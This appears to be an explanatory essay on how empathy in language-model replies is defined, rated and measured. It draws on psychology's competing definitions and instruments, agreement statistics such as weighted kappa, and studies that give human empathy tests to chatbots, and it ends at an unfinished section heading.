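# Defining and Measuring Empathy in Language-Model Output

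## What is measured when a model's reply is called empathetic

Empathy is, roughly, the capacity to grasp what another person is going through and respond to it. Researchers now apply the word to text written by large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They collect a model's replies to people with troubles, have each reply rated, and report the result as a measure of the model's empathy. The rater may be a psychologist, a paid online worker, the person with the trouble, or a second language model. Companies already use LLMs in customer service and health care, so these ratings can matter a great deal. Their meaning depends on several choices, and the setting of the conversation affects all of them.

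A user might write, "My father died last week and I need to cancel his phone contract." In a grief chat, a good reply focuses on the death. It might ask what the father was like, or how the week has been, and leave the contract for later. At the phone company's service desk, the same questions would be intrusive. A good reply there offers brief condolences, names the one document the company needs, and closes the account as soon as the document arrives. On a legal information line, the sender needs to know whether the contract ends at death, who may cancel it, and whether the estate owes the remaining charges. Warmth does no harm there, but falsely reassuring the sender that "you won't owe anything" could. A rater who gives points for questions about the sender's feelings will rank the grief reply first and mark the other two down, though each reply suits its setting.

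### Kinds of empathy

Psychologists define empathy in many competing ways, but most distinguish cognitive from affective empathy. *Cognitive empathy* is understanding what another person thinks, feels or wants. In the phone contract example, it would include noticing that the sender may be exhausted and wants one task off the list. *Affective empathy*, also called emotional empathy, is having a feeling in response to another person's feeling, as when a clerk reads the message and feels a pang. *Compassion* is concern for another person with a wish to help.

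Papers differ on where compassion fits in this scheme. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*, put it under emotional empathy, with sympathy (sorrow at someone's present suffering) and tenderness (warmth towards someone who seems vulnerable). Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, treat concern and the willingness to make an effort for someone as a third kind, "motivational empathy", alongside the other two. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) uses "compassionate empathy" to include understanding a feeling, sharing it and being moved to help. The choice of definition changes scores, because the message from the clerk who closes the account promptly shows some empathy if willingness to help counts, but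 not if empathy is limited to understanding and feeling.

### Felt, expressed and perceived empathy

*Felt empathy* is the writer's inner state, such as understanding, feeling or a wish to help. A person can have it and still write a clumsy reply. *Expressed empathy* is wording that conveys understanding or concern, whatever the writer feels. *Perceived empathy* is how empathetic the reply seems to the person judging it.

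Even in people, the empathy someone feels does not always match the empathy they express. In an experiment on coaching, Kumar and colleagues had 968 participants offer support in text chats to an LLM that played someone with a problem, such as a lost job or a relative with cancer. An LLM judge scored the participants' messages, raising the score for validating emotions, showing understanding and encouraging the partner to say more, and lowering it for giving unsolicited advice, turning the talk to oneself and dismissing feelings. Participants' answers to two questionnaires on how empathetic they generally are explained at most 0.4% of the variation in the scores. After each chat, participants also rated how far they had empathized with their partner's experiences and feelings. These ratings covered feelings in the moment rather than general disposition, but they predicted the scores no better.

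Researchers have no agreed way to establish whether a language model feels anything. With people, they usually rely on self-report, but a model's "I feel so sad for you" is more of the output under examination, and it counts as expressed empathy. Assessing expressed empathy requires only the text, while assessing perceived empathy requires the text and a reader. Two people who disagree about whether models have feelings can therefore apply the same rating guide to the same reply and arrive at the same score. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, deliberately setting aside empathy as a trait to examine how words may make someone feel empathized with. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise defines perceived empathy by the user's experience of a response as emotionally aware and supportive,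 and warns against reading a felt state into it.

Older terms for empathy fit language models badly. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* defines affective empathy as the ability to experience another person's emotions, and includes that definition in a prompt telling a model to improve the affective empathy of a reply, though the model can improve only the wording. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) defines affective empathy as the capacity to generate a response that fits the other person's state, which doesn't require feeling anything. Researchers can score that capacity, but it is close to what others call expressed empathy. Two papers can therefore report on a model's "affective empathy" while using the term in different senses.

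### From a concept to a score

Empathy is a *construct*, a quality that researchers infer from signs because they cannot observe it directly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who test AI systems should adopt the social sciences' method for turning a construct into a number, and they describe four levels. The first is the background concept, which covers all the loosely related things people mean by the word. The second is an explicit definition, which researchers select from those meanings and which states what observable signs count. The third is an instrument for detecting those signs, which can be a questionnaire, a labelling guide for human raters, or a prompt for an LLM judge. The fourth is the set of scores that researchers get by applying the instrument to a set of replies. The signs and the scoring rules together make up the *operational definition*.

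Machine learning researchers often skip the explicit definition. Wallach and colleagues describe how they go straight from the background concept to an instrument, which leaves paid raters to rely on their own, possibly contradictory, understandings. Written definitions can also be faulty. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested using language models to draft a full definition of "digital empathy", identifies two faults. A definition can leave its scope unsettled, or it can be so specific that it wrongly excludes some cases and wrongly admits others. "Responds suitably to the user's feelings" has the first fault because it leaves "suitably" undefined. "Names the user's emotion and asks a follow-up question" has the second, since it excludes the phone company's quick cancellation but admits a reply such as "you must be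 heartbroken, how are you coping?" that never mentions the contract.

Even when empathy is well defined, an instrument may measure something else. EPITOME, one of the instruments that Kumar and colleagues compared in 2025, is a labelling guide for support messages. Its raters give 0 for no communication, 1 for weak and 2 for strong on each of three points: warmth or concern, attempts to explore the seeker's experience, and signs of having understood it. The good service-desk reply would probably earn a 1 for its condolence and a 0 for exploration. Raters using Perceived Empathy, another of the instruments, estimate how far the reply would make the other person feel understood, validated or cared for. A paper could report either result as an empathy score, but EPITOME raters look for empathy expressed in the words, while Perceived Empathy raters predict another person's reaction. Judges also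 respond to features that no definition mentions. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) reports that both human and LLM judges tend to favour answers with rich formatting or fake references, whether or not the answers are correct.

Once the instrument exists, researchers still have to decide which messages to test and how to combine the ratings. Adding EPITOME's three ratings into one total gives a question about the seeker's week the same weight as an expression of concern. A phone company can learn very little about its service desk from an average rating over grief messages, however careful the raters were. Wallach and colleagues want researchers to recheck an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context.

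### Who does the judging

Three parties can judge the same exchange: the replier, the *seeker* (who describes a problem or feeling and receives the reply) and a *third-party rater* (who scores a reply written to another person). Each has different information, and they often disagree.

People may overrate the empathy of their own replies because they know what they meant. In the coaching experiment by Kumar and colleagues, 87% of participants reported having shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while the LLM judge found that 9% had done so effectively. For encouraging the partner to say more, the figures were 74% and 18%. The size of these gaps depends on how strict the judge was, but strictness does not explain why the two sets of ratings were almost unrelated. That may be partly because most self-ratings were near the top of the scale, which left little variation to compare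 with the judge's ratings. A model that grades its own replies is also judging its own work, but it has only the text to go on.

Lahnala and colleagues consider seekers' first-person accounts of what they felt more accurate than a third party's inferences from language or behaviour. Seekers may also see empathy in things that a labelling guide leaves out. The chatbot users in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) counted helping as part of empathy, and one described perceiving empathy in practical guidance. A bereaved customer who wanted to be finished in two minutes might well see empathy in practical help too.

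Third-party raters can score hundreds of replies by one rule, which makes comparisons between models practical, but they have to guess how the seeker experienced each reply. In their 2025 comparison, Kumar and colleagues had seekers' own ratings for some replies, and found that untrained online workers came closer to those ratings than experts in communication did. They suspect that a wish to be agreeable inflates both groups' ratings, in which case the closer match would not show that the workers understood the seekers better. If they are wrong, the experts were scoring something that seekers do not much care about.

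An LLM judge is usually a third-party rater as well. The judge in the coaching experiment agreed well with human third-party raters. When 150 people chose the more empathetic of two conversations, they picked the one with the higher LLM score 93% of the time if the scores were ten points apart, 73% if they were five points apart, and no more often than chance if they were one point apart. But an LLM had played the seeker, so the result shows only that third-party raters agreed, and there was no human seeker whose experience could be compared with their ratings.

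### Reliability and construct validity

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated or independent scorings of the same thing agree. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is named after. If two raters give a 2 to every reply containing "sorry for your loss", their scores will agree with each other and stay the same over time, but they will only measure whether the phrase appears. Lamichhane and Yue (2026), in *TripleGrader*, a paper on software for grading machine-extracted facts, make the same point about their own graders, who can agree because they misunderstand the guideline in the same way. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, people commonly assume that reliable ratings are valid. This may be partly because reliability is much easier to measure.

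LLM judges can score so consistently that it is easy to mistake their scores for valid ones. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) had a model score submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI regulation for how much concern they showed about safety, rights and explainability. Five runs agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations above 0.99 (1 is perfect agreement). For 348 of the submissions, the same organisations had also answered survey questions on these three topics. The correlations between the model's scores and the survey answers ranged from 0.03 to 0.18.

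Survey answers may not describe an organisation accurately either. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina think the model's scores reflected how prominently a text voices a concern, while the survey recorded how strong the respondent said the concern was. Anyone who relied on the model's scores alone to learn what respondents would report would still have been badly misled, and running the model more times would not have revealed the problem. Similarly, a reply could express sympathy prominently without the seeker feeling understood.

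Low reliability is a problem of its own. Scores that vary at random cannot track empathy or anything else, which is why *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) calls agreement necessary but not sufficient. For empathy, even the claim that agreement is necessary needs some qualification, because two readers can reasonably want different things from a reply, and their disagreement is then information about the readers.

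Checking validity requires evidence from outside the rating exercise. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of validity, and a few apply easily here. Researchers can compare the scores with seekers' own ratings (convergent validity), check that the scores do not simply rise with politeness or length (discriminant validity), or test whether they predict an expected outcome, such as people returning to a grief chat (predictive validity).

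### Weighted kappa

The simplest measure of agreement between two raters is the percentage of replies to which they give the same score. Its weakness is that raters agree by luck too. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, compare this to flipping two coins at once, which will match about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck, and *weighted kappa* also penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It equals 1 minus the weighted observed disagreement divided by the weighted disagreement expected by chance. With squared distances as weights, the version that Kumar and colleagues used in 2025, the formula is

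$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of replies that the first rater scored $i$ and the second scored $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if each rater kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. Lamichhane and Yue also divide each squared distance by the square of the scale's range, but this factor cancels out. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

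Suppose two raters score ten replies on a 0-1-2 scale, and compare two sets of results.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Paired scores | (0,0) three times, (1,1) three times, (2,2) twice, (0,1) once, (1,2) once | (2,2) eight times, (1,2) once, (2,1) once |
| Exact agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Weighted observed disagreement | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Weighted chance disagreement | 1.20 | 0.18 |
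| Weighted kappa | 0.83 | −0.11 |

The observed disagreement is the same in both cases. Two of the ten replies have scores one point apart, and one squared is one, so the average squared difference is 0.20. The disagreement expected by chance differs. In the first case, one rater gave four 0s, four 1s and two 2s, and the other gave three 0s, four 1s and three 2s. If their scores were paired at random, they would be one point apart 48% of the time and two points apart 18% of the time, so the expected disagreement is 0.48 × 1 + 0.18 × 4 = 1.20. Kappa is 1 − 0.20/1.20, or 0.83. In the second case, each rater gave nine 2s and one 1. Scores paired at random would be one point apart 18% of the time and never further apart, so kappa is 1 − 0.20/0.18, or −0.11.

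Kappa is negative despite 80% agreement because each rater marked down one reply, and they chose different ones. This suggests that they cannot tell the weaker replies from the stronger, but the evidence is thin because kappa would have been 1 if both had marked down the same reply.

The same thing happens with real data. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two tax law experts graded the form of 28 LLM-written summaries from 1 to 5. Their grades were identical 78.6% of the time and never more than a point apart, yet weighted kappa was −0.11, because nearly every grade was a 4 or a 5. Unweighted kappa can be low for the same reason. In data used by Kowalska and colleagues, two examiners gave matching verdicts on the left eyes of 53 out of 60 dogs, but kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that both verdicts were about equally common,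 still with 53 matches, kappa rose to 0.77.

Piccioli and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC2 for such data, which is designed to be robust to bunched scores. That is reasonable for measuring whether two raters give similar scores. The low kappa is less misleading for judging whether their scores separate better replies from worse ones, but readers also need to see the spread of scores. Empathy ratings of a capable model are prone to bunching, and when nearly every reply in a test earns a 2, there are almost no differences for the raters to distinguish.

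## How psychologists define and test empathy, and where the two come apart

Researchers need a definition of empathy to know what their raters agree about, because agreement statistics measure only how much they agree. Psychology is the obvious place to look for one. Psychologists have used the word "empathy" since Edward Titchener adapted it from the German *Einfühlung* over a century ago, and they have built hundreds of instruments to measure it. They still disagree about what it means, and their instruments often measure something other than what their definitions describe.

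### Forty-three definitions

Cuff, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Empathy*, collected 43 definitions of empathy by following references from key papers in English. They wanted a spread of viewpoints rather than a complete list, so the collection doesn't show how popular each view is. They broke the definitions into clauses, compared them, and found eight points of disagreement.

| Question | How the definitions differ | The view of Cuff and colleagues |
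|---|---|---|
| Is empathy distinct from sympathy and compassion? | Some merge them; others separate feeling *as* someone from feeling *for* them | Yes |
| Is it cognitive or affective? | 8 mention only affective elements, 6 only cognitive ones, 17 both | Both |
| Must the two people's emotions match? | Some require a match; others merely allow one | They are similar, never identical |
| Must the other person be present? | Most assume so; a few allow absent or fictional people | No |
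| Does the empathizer know whose feeling it is? | Some require this; none denies it | Yes, with some merging of self and other |
| Is it a trait or a passing state? | Over a quarter call it an ability or capacity; others tie it to the situation | Both play a part |
| Does it include behaviour? | A few definitions include it | No, though it can motivate behaviour |
| Is it automatic or controlled? | Most ignore the question | Both |

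Cuff and colleagues define empathy as an emotional response that resembles the emotion a person perceives and understands in someone else, along with the recognition that the feeling came from outside. By this definition, a written reply is behaviour, so it can at most be evidence of empathy in the writer. Understanding without emotion doesn't qualify either, and they suggest calling it "empathic understanding", a term from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. Researchers can still score expressed or perceived empathy in a chatbot's text, but they cannot cite this definition as the basis for doing so.

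The distinction between empathy and sympathy can matter in practice. Cuff and colleagues cite a study in which physicians read about an upset patient and chose between replying "I understand how you feel" and "I feel sorry for you". Physicians with the more sympathetic approach used more hospital resources. The study doesn't show that sympathy caused this, but a rater who gives both replies the same score for warmth would miss a distinction that correlated with how the physicians worked.

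### Measures that do not match the definition

*Empathy Present and Future* (Hall and Schwartz, 2019) compared how researchers defined empathy with how they measured it in 393 studies from 2001 to 2013 and 96 from 2017. The measure did not fully match the researchers' own definition almost half the time, according to an essay Hall and Schwartz wrote for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Some definitions had one element, others had five or six, and some studies gave no definition. The 489 studies used 72 different instruments, according to *Neuronal Correlates of Empathy* (Almeida, Prata and colleagues, 2024).

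Full correspondence between definition and measure is a demanding standard. Researchers who define empathy as understanding plus shared feeling but measure only understanding don't meet it, though their findings about understanding may be sound. Other authors mislead readers when they cite those results as findings about "empathy" without saying how it was measured, which Hall and Schwartz say is common.

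Research on teaching empathy to medical staff also shows a mismatch between definitions and tests. *Could Empathy Be Taught?* (2025) reviewed 14 studies of training with advanced technologies, nine of which defined empathy. *Consistency Analysis in Medical Empathy Intervention Research* compared the dimensions of empathy in each study's definition, training and test, and found no study in which all three fully matched. Three studies used measures that covered no dimension of empathy.

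When a study of chatbot replies doesn't define empathy for its raters, they rely on their own understanding of the word. In *How do laypeople define empathy?*, Hall, Schwartz and Duong (2020) asked 99 people to define it in their own words and coded the answers for ten components. Taking another person's perspective came up most often. Nobody mentioned personal distress, the anxious upset that some people feel in emotional situations, although researchers often count it as empathy. In an SPSP essay, the three write that a sizeable minority described connecting or bonding with people, which researchers seldom include.

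The 191 participants in that study and the 351 in a second one rated how well a list of behaviours and tendencies fitted their own definition of empathy. The items fell into four groups: warm and helpful responses, perceptiveness about other people, taking their perspective, and anxious reactivity. People who saw perceptiveness as empathy tended to see perspective-taking as empathy too. Otherwise, endorsing one group was only weakly related to endorsing another. A team that repeated the work in 2025 called its result a successful partial replication, and FORRT's replication atlas lists the outcome for *How do laypeople define empathy?* as mixed. If the finding holds for the online workers who rate chatbot replies, two careful raters could disagree about a reply because they are scoring different qualities.

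### What each type of measure misses

*Measures of empathy and compassion* (2024) found 503 measures in 559 articles on developing or validating them. The main types differ in whose account the researcher relies on.

Self-report questionnaires take the word of the person under assessment. The most used is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, by the psychologist Mark Davis, which appeared in 36% of the studies that Hall and Schwartz reviewed. Respondents rate 28 statements from 0 (a poor description of them) to 4 (a very good one). *Culture–Sex Interaction and the Self-Report Empathy in Australians and Mainland Chinese* gives a sample from each of its four subscales, which have seven statements apiece:

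- **Perspective-taking:** trying to understand friends "better by imagining how things look from their perspective".
- **Empathic concern:** "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me."
- **Personal distress:** going "to pieces" at the sight of someone who badly needs help in an emergency.
- **Fantasy:** feeling, after a play or film, like one of the characters.

Davis built the index as four separate scales, but *Investigation on the Rationality of the Extant Ways of Scoring the Interpersonal Reactivity Index* reports that researchers who regard empathy as one general quality add them up. Each subscale runs from 0 to 28, so someone with full marks for perspective-taking and concern, and none for distress and fantasy, gets the same total of 56 as someone who panics in emergencies, gets absorbed in films, and neither considers other people's views nor cares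 about their troubles. Even when researchers keep the subscales separate, they learn only what people believe about themselves in general, not whether a respondent understood a particular person or what the respondent then said.

The social psychologist Daniel Batson had participants learn of someone in need and then rate how strongly they felt each emotion on a list of adjectives at that moment. Words such as "sympathetic", "tender" and "moved" count towards empathic concern, while "alarmed", "upset" and "troubled" count towards personal distress. A widely used dataset of people's reactions to news stories takes its labels from this scale. *These Things Called Empathy* (Batson, 2011) distinguishes eight phenomena called empathy, and describes empathic concern as feeling *for* the other person rather than *as* the other person. Cuff and colleagues call almost exactly this sympathy and exclude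 it from empathy, so a participant with the highest score for concern on Batson's scale may have shown no empathy by their definition. The ratings also don't measure accuracy, so a reader could score high for feeling tender towards a widow who is in fact mostly relieved.

Empathic-accuracy tasks test how well people infer what someone else is thinking or feeling. Researchers usually film someone in conversation, and that person (the target) then watches the film and reports what they were thinking or feeling at various moments. An observer watches the same film and guesses, and the researchers score how closely each guess matches the target's report. Cuff and colleagues point out that targets can misread their own emotions, so a perceptive observer may be marked wrong. Scores also depend on who the target is. Cuff and colleagues cite a study in which violent men were less accurate about their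 wives than about women they didn't know. A high score also doesn't show that the observer is kind, since manipulators need to read people accurately too.

Other performance tests use a fixed answer key. *Social cognition in borderline personality disorder* describes the Multifaceted Empathy Test, in which participants look at photographs of people in emotionally charged situations and pick the right emotion from a list of four. The test is quick to score, but outside a test people have to identify emotions without a list, and picking "sad" doesn't show what the participant would do next.

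Patients and observers can also rate empathy. In the measure by Stewart Mercer and colleagues, patients rate how good the doctor was during an appointment at things like putting them at ease and really listening. *Investigating the relation between self-assessment and patients' assessments of physicians-in-training empathy*, from three Brazilian teaching hospitals, compared two patient-rated instruments with two self-assessments, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index and the Jefferson Scale of Physician Empathy, the latter designed specifically for health care. Because patient ratings measure perceived empathy, they come closest to what most chatbot researchers want to know. They are weak evidence of what the doctor felt, and a doctor with a soothing manner may score well despite misunderstanding the complaint.

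### Self-ratings and performance

People who think they understand others well barely do better than anyone else on performance tests of that ability, which suggests that questionnaires and performance tests measure different things. *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (Murphy and Lilienfeld, 2019) pooled 85 studies with 14,327 participants and found that self-rated cognitive empathy explained about 1% of the variation in performance, equivalent to a correlation of about .10. An earlier pooled analysis by Hall and others found a correlation of .12.

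A correlation of .10 is of almost no use for judging individuals. If both scores are normally distributed, the person with the higher self-rating in a random pair will also do better on the test about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Self-rated *affective* empathy predicted performance on the cognitive tests about as well as self-rated cognitive empathy did, which is a reason to doubt that the subscales measure what their names suggest.

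Averages over many studies might hide stronger links between particular skills. Results in the two analyses ranged from −.24 to .48, and Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues (2022) suspected that earlier researchers had lumped together different abilities. *Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition* used data from 2,376 people in three studies and separated self-rated perspective-taking from the self-rated tendency to catch other people's positive or negative emotions. It also separated tests of recognising emotions, inferring thoughts, empathic accuracy and sharing feelings. It still found little evidence linking any self-rating to any ability. How easily people identified their own emotions was a better predictor of these abilities.

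Two studies from 2026 give a slightly more mixed picture. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* found that questionnaire scores and scores on the Multifaceted Empathy Test were unrelated for cognitive empathy (−.06) but correlated at .31 for affective empathy. The affective correlation may be higher partly because that part of the test is also a self-report, in which participants say how strongly they feel for the people in the photographs. *Introducing the Naturalistic Expression Labeling Task (NELT)* found a small but reliable link (.12) between cognitive empathy and naming the emotion in natural facial expressions, after allowing for other predictors. Performance on the same task correlated at .37 with general cognitive ability, so a good part of what looks like a talent for reading faces may be ordinary test-taking ability.

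The reason for the gap is less clear. Murphy and Lilienfeld tested an old worry that people lack the insight to judge how well they read others' thoughts and feelings. Sunahara and colleagues add that people who describe themselves in general draw on settled beliefs rather than memories of particular occasions, and that a tendency differs from an ability. Someone may be very good at seeing another person's point of view but seldom try. The tests could also be at fault, if choosing labels for photographs has little to do with understanding a friend. A weak correlation doesn't show which instrument is worse, but it does mean that neither can replace the other.

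### Identifying an emotion and sharing it

A performance test can also combine two abilities in a single score. In *Are we really measuring empathy?*, Coll, Viding and colleagues (2017) argue that sharing another person's state, the usual definition of empathy in neuroscience, requires first identifying that state, and that common experiments don't separate the two steps. A finding that a group "lacks empathy" therefore doesn't show which step failed.

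Suppose one participant watches a film of a frightened woman, thinks she is angry, and becomes angry too. Another recognises that she is frightened but feels nothing. If researchers measure how closely each participant's emotion matches the woman's, both score low, for opposite reasons. The first shares emotions readily but needs practice in recognising them, which the second does not need.

Coll and colleagues propose measuring the steps separately. One score would measure emotion identification, which is how well participants recognise what the other person feels. A second would measure affect sharing, which is how far recognising a state produces a corresponding state in the participant. In the film experiment, the researchers would ask what each participant thought the woman was feeling, then compare that answer with the participant's own emotion. The angry participant would then score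 low on identification and high on sharing. Existing experiments would need changes to collect both answers, and sharing would remain hard to measure because it depends on self-report or on bodily signs that researchers have to interpret.

The distinction between recognising an emotion and sharing it applies only partly to text. A rater can mark a model's reply as wrong if it misidentifies an emotion, for example by saying "you must be furious" to someone who is frightened. But the rater has only the reply's wording by which to judge shared emotion, so a low score for emotional warmth can't show that the model recognised the fear and failed to share it.

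### Human tests given to language models

Some researchers give models the same tests that people take instead of studying their replies. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) tested six small and five large language models between June and November 2024. They started a fresh chat for each test and compared the scores with published results for people. They used three tests of cognitive empathy and the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire for affective empathy. The table shows the three strongest models they tested. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

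| Test | Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange Stories Revised | Explain characters' lies, bluffs and misunderstandings | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.51 (British 8-year-olds) |
| Situational Test of Emotional Understanding | Choose the emotion a situation would produce | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 (psychology students) |
| Seeing Emotions in the Eyes | Identify emotions from pictures of eyes | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 (master's students) |
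| Toronto Empathy Questionnaire | Rate statements about one's own feelings | 14 | 12.5 | 12 | About 44.5 (psychology undergraduates) |

Williams and Rosman conclude that large models consistently outperformed humans on cognitive empathy but fell well below them on affective empathy. The claim about cognitive empathy is too strong. The Strange Stories comparison was with children, the best of whom were eight years old. Its significance test gave U = 16 and p = .021, which is the result one gets from comparing four averages, one for each type of story, with four others, so it ignored how much individual children varied. On the emotional understanding test, GPT-4o clearly outscored the psychology students, while the other two models scored about the same as them. On the pictures, two of the three models did much worse than people, and GPT-4o's lead was not statistically significant.

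The students' standard deviation of 0.11 measures variation between people, so it is not directly comparable to GPT-4o's 0.01, which measures variation across repeated tests of one model. The models' training data may also have included the published questions or discussions of them. Williams and Rosman reordered the material to stop models from exploiting its layout, but reordering would not remove answers a model had already learned.

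The Toronto questionnaire results are stranger. Five of the models scored 0 out of 64, and none scored above 14. The questionnaire has 16 statements, each worth 0 to 4, and half are negative, so agreeing with them lowers the score. Answering "never" to everything should therefore give 32. A true 0 would mean claiming never to feel for others and always to be indifferent to them. It seems likelier that refusals counted as zeros, or that somebody added up the answers without reversing the negative items. Williams and Rosman describe the score as the sum of the responses, which leaves both possibilities open. Either would make the comparison with undergraduates meaningless.

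Even a properly scored questionnaire would be weak evidence about a model's replies. Williams and Rosman told the model to answer as if evaluating its own emotional experiences, and a model trained to deny having feelings will presumably give low ratings. The same model can still write "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting" to someone seeking support. Williams and Rosman also cite research in which readers rated a model's answers to health questions as more empathetic than physicians'. Even for humans, general empathy questionnaires barely predicted how empathetically people wrote in the coaching experiment by Kumar and colleagues.

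The cognitive tests are more plausibly relevant. TinyLlama, the smallest model, averaged 0.38 out of 4 on the Strange Stories, and a model that cannot spot a white lie will probably miss what a seeker means by "I'm fine, really". A low score is a reasonable warning, but a high score is much weaker evidence that a model will reply well, because recognising an emotion doesn't determine what to write about it. A model could correctly identify the bereaved phone customer's exhaustion and then prolong the conversation with questions about it. Even the three models that scored 4.00 on every type of story might write very different replies.

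Williams and Rosman nonetheless infer from their results that language models have strong potential for companionship and personalised emotional support. They did not score any replies to seekers, so they are assuming that test performance carries over. Researchers could check this by giving a range of models the tests, collecting each model's replies to the same seekers, and seeing whether the models that do best on the tests also write the replies that seekers find most understanding. Psychologists have spent decades running such checks on people, with the disappointing results described above. Even a test validated on people would need to be validated again on models.

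### Measuring the parts separately

Disagreement over definitions need not prevent measurement. Intelligence, health and personality also have several dimensions, and researchers measure them by naming the parts and testing each one. Almeida and colleagues treat empathy the same way, following work that divides it into sharing another person's emotional state, understanding their mind, and being motivated to help. They also cite a review by Eklund and Meranius that found four elements common to many definitions: the empathizer understands, feels and shares another person's world, while keeping self and other distinct. On this view, the 43 definitions are different selections from a fairly short list of elements, so they differ less than they appear to.

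Evidence from daily life gives the reply some support. Sunahara and colleagues cite a study that asked people about empathy during their day. Perspective-taking, catching emotions and feeling concern nearly always occurred together, and each appeared alone only 5% of the time, which would explain why one word for all of them feels natural. But parts that occur together can still have different effects. In another study they cite, people with more empathic concern did better on tests of understanding others, while those who caught emotions more easily did worse. This pattern appeared only when the researchers analysed the two together and removed what they had in common, and adding them into one score would have hidden it.

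Existing instruments rarely measure the narrower aspects of empathy separately. Murphy (2019), in *The Varieties of Self-Reported Empathic Tendencies*, found that no single questionnaire on emotional empathy distinctly measured more than one or two narrow aspects, and set out to develop scales for a broader range. Hall and Schwartz would often replace the word "empathy" with the names of the narrower aspects.

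An instrument named for one component of empathy may not measure that component. For example, people's ratings of their own perspective-taking barely predict how well they work out what someone else is thinking. Each component therefore needs its own evidence of validity. The list of components also needs to change for language models, because two of the four common ones, feeling and sharing, describe the empathizer's inner state, which a rater can't score from a reply. A rater can still score whether the reply shows correct understanding, expresses concern, and helps, and a model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

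## The argument for a separate definition for each use

Researchers who score understanding, concern and help separately still have to decide which scores matter for a particular chatbot. One proposal is to define empathy separately for each use, because different uses need different abilities. A system can have some of the abilities people call empathy without the others. A hospital or a phone company can't judge from a single empathy score whether a system is empathetic enough for its purpose, because the score doesn't show which abilities the system has.

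### Empathy for pain and for sadness

Psychologists have made a similar argument about people. *The Little Black Box*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, argues that disagreement about empathy persists partly because researchers simplify, remove or ignore the context in which people feel it. People feel empathy for grieving friends and for partners they have frustrated. Two researchers who each study one of these situations may reach different conclusions about "empathy" and both be right about the situation they studied. The article's main example contrasts empathy for someone in pain with empathy for someone who is sad.

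*Profiles in empathy* (2020) examined much the same contrast by comparing reactions to physical and emotional suffering. Jennifer Stellar, one of the researchers, described the results in The Varsity's *Compassion and alarm explaining the human responses to different types of suffering* (2020). People were more likely to feel compassion and sympathy at emotional suffering, and anxiety and alarm at physical suffering. They tended to respond to emotional suffering by comforting the person, for instance with optimism or humour, and to physical suffering with practical help, such as bandaging a wound or calling for assistance. Stellar counts alarm at an injury as part of empathy, although many psychologists treat it as a self-centred reaction that competes with concern.

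Fabi, Weber and Leuthold (2019), in *Empathic concern and personal distress depend on situational but not dispositional factors*, showed 58 students pictures of people with short descriptions. In some descriptions the person's mother had just died, in others the person had violent chest pain, and in the rest nothing was wrong. The students rated their own concern (feeling compassionate, moved or tender) and distress (feeling worried, alarmed or distressed) on an eight-point scale. With the ratings for the neutral pictures subtracted, concern exceeded distress by 1.44 points for grief, while distress exceeded concern by 0.65 points for chest pain. Both reactions varied with the kind of suffering but not with the students' scores on a general empathy questionnaire.

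Chest pain is a special case, though, because a colleague who clutches his chest may be about to die. The students may have reacted to the emergency rather than to the pain, and a comparison between grief and chronic back pain might give a different result. Concern and distress also correlated at .78, so they usually rose and fell together even though the balance between them shifted.

Other evidence suggests that the components can separate, but it is mixed. Yaghoubi Jami, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Do Histories of Painful Life Experiences Affect the Expression of Empathy*, showed 33 students pictures of strangers in physical or psychological pain. Students who had lost someone close reported being better able to imagine the situation of people in psychological pain, but their affective empathy was no different. Heyers, Schrödter and colleagues (2025), in *(State) empathy*, a review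 of how situations alter empathy, cite brain research finding that cognitive and affective empathy rely partly on different circuits. They also cite a study in which acute stress raised affective empathy but left cognitive empathy unchanged, although other studies found that stress improved the recognition of emotions. They warn against generalising from research on pain, which makes up much of the laboratory work on empathy.

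*How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* suggests that contexts don't need to be divided very finely. Whether the other person's emotion was pleasant or unpleasant explained 27% of the variation in people's distress, 4% in how far they shared the emotion, and less than 1% in perspective-taking. Knowing the specific emotion didn't improve the predictions for any aspect of empathy, so a separate definition for every emotion would probably be wasted effort.

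The contrast between injury and grief in these studies also applies to chatbots, even though the studies measured what observers felt and a chatbot's users care about the reply. "Call an ambulance now, and tell me if he stops breathing" is a good answer to someone whose colleague has collapsed, but a rater who counts expressions of sympathy would score it zero.

### Seventeen distinctions
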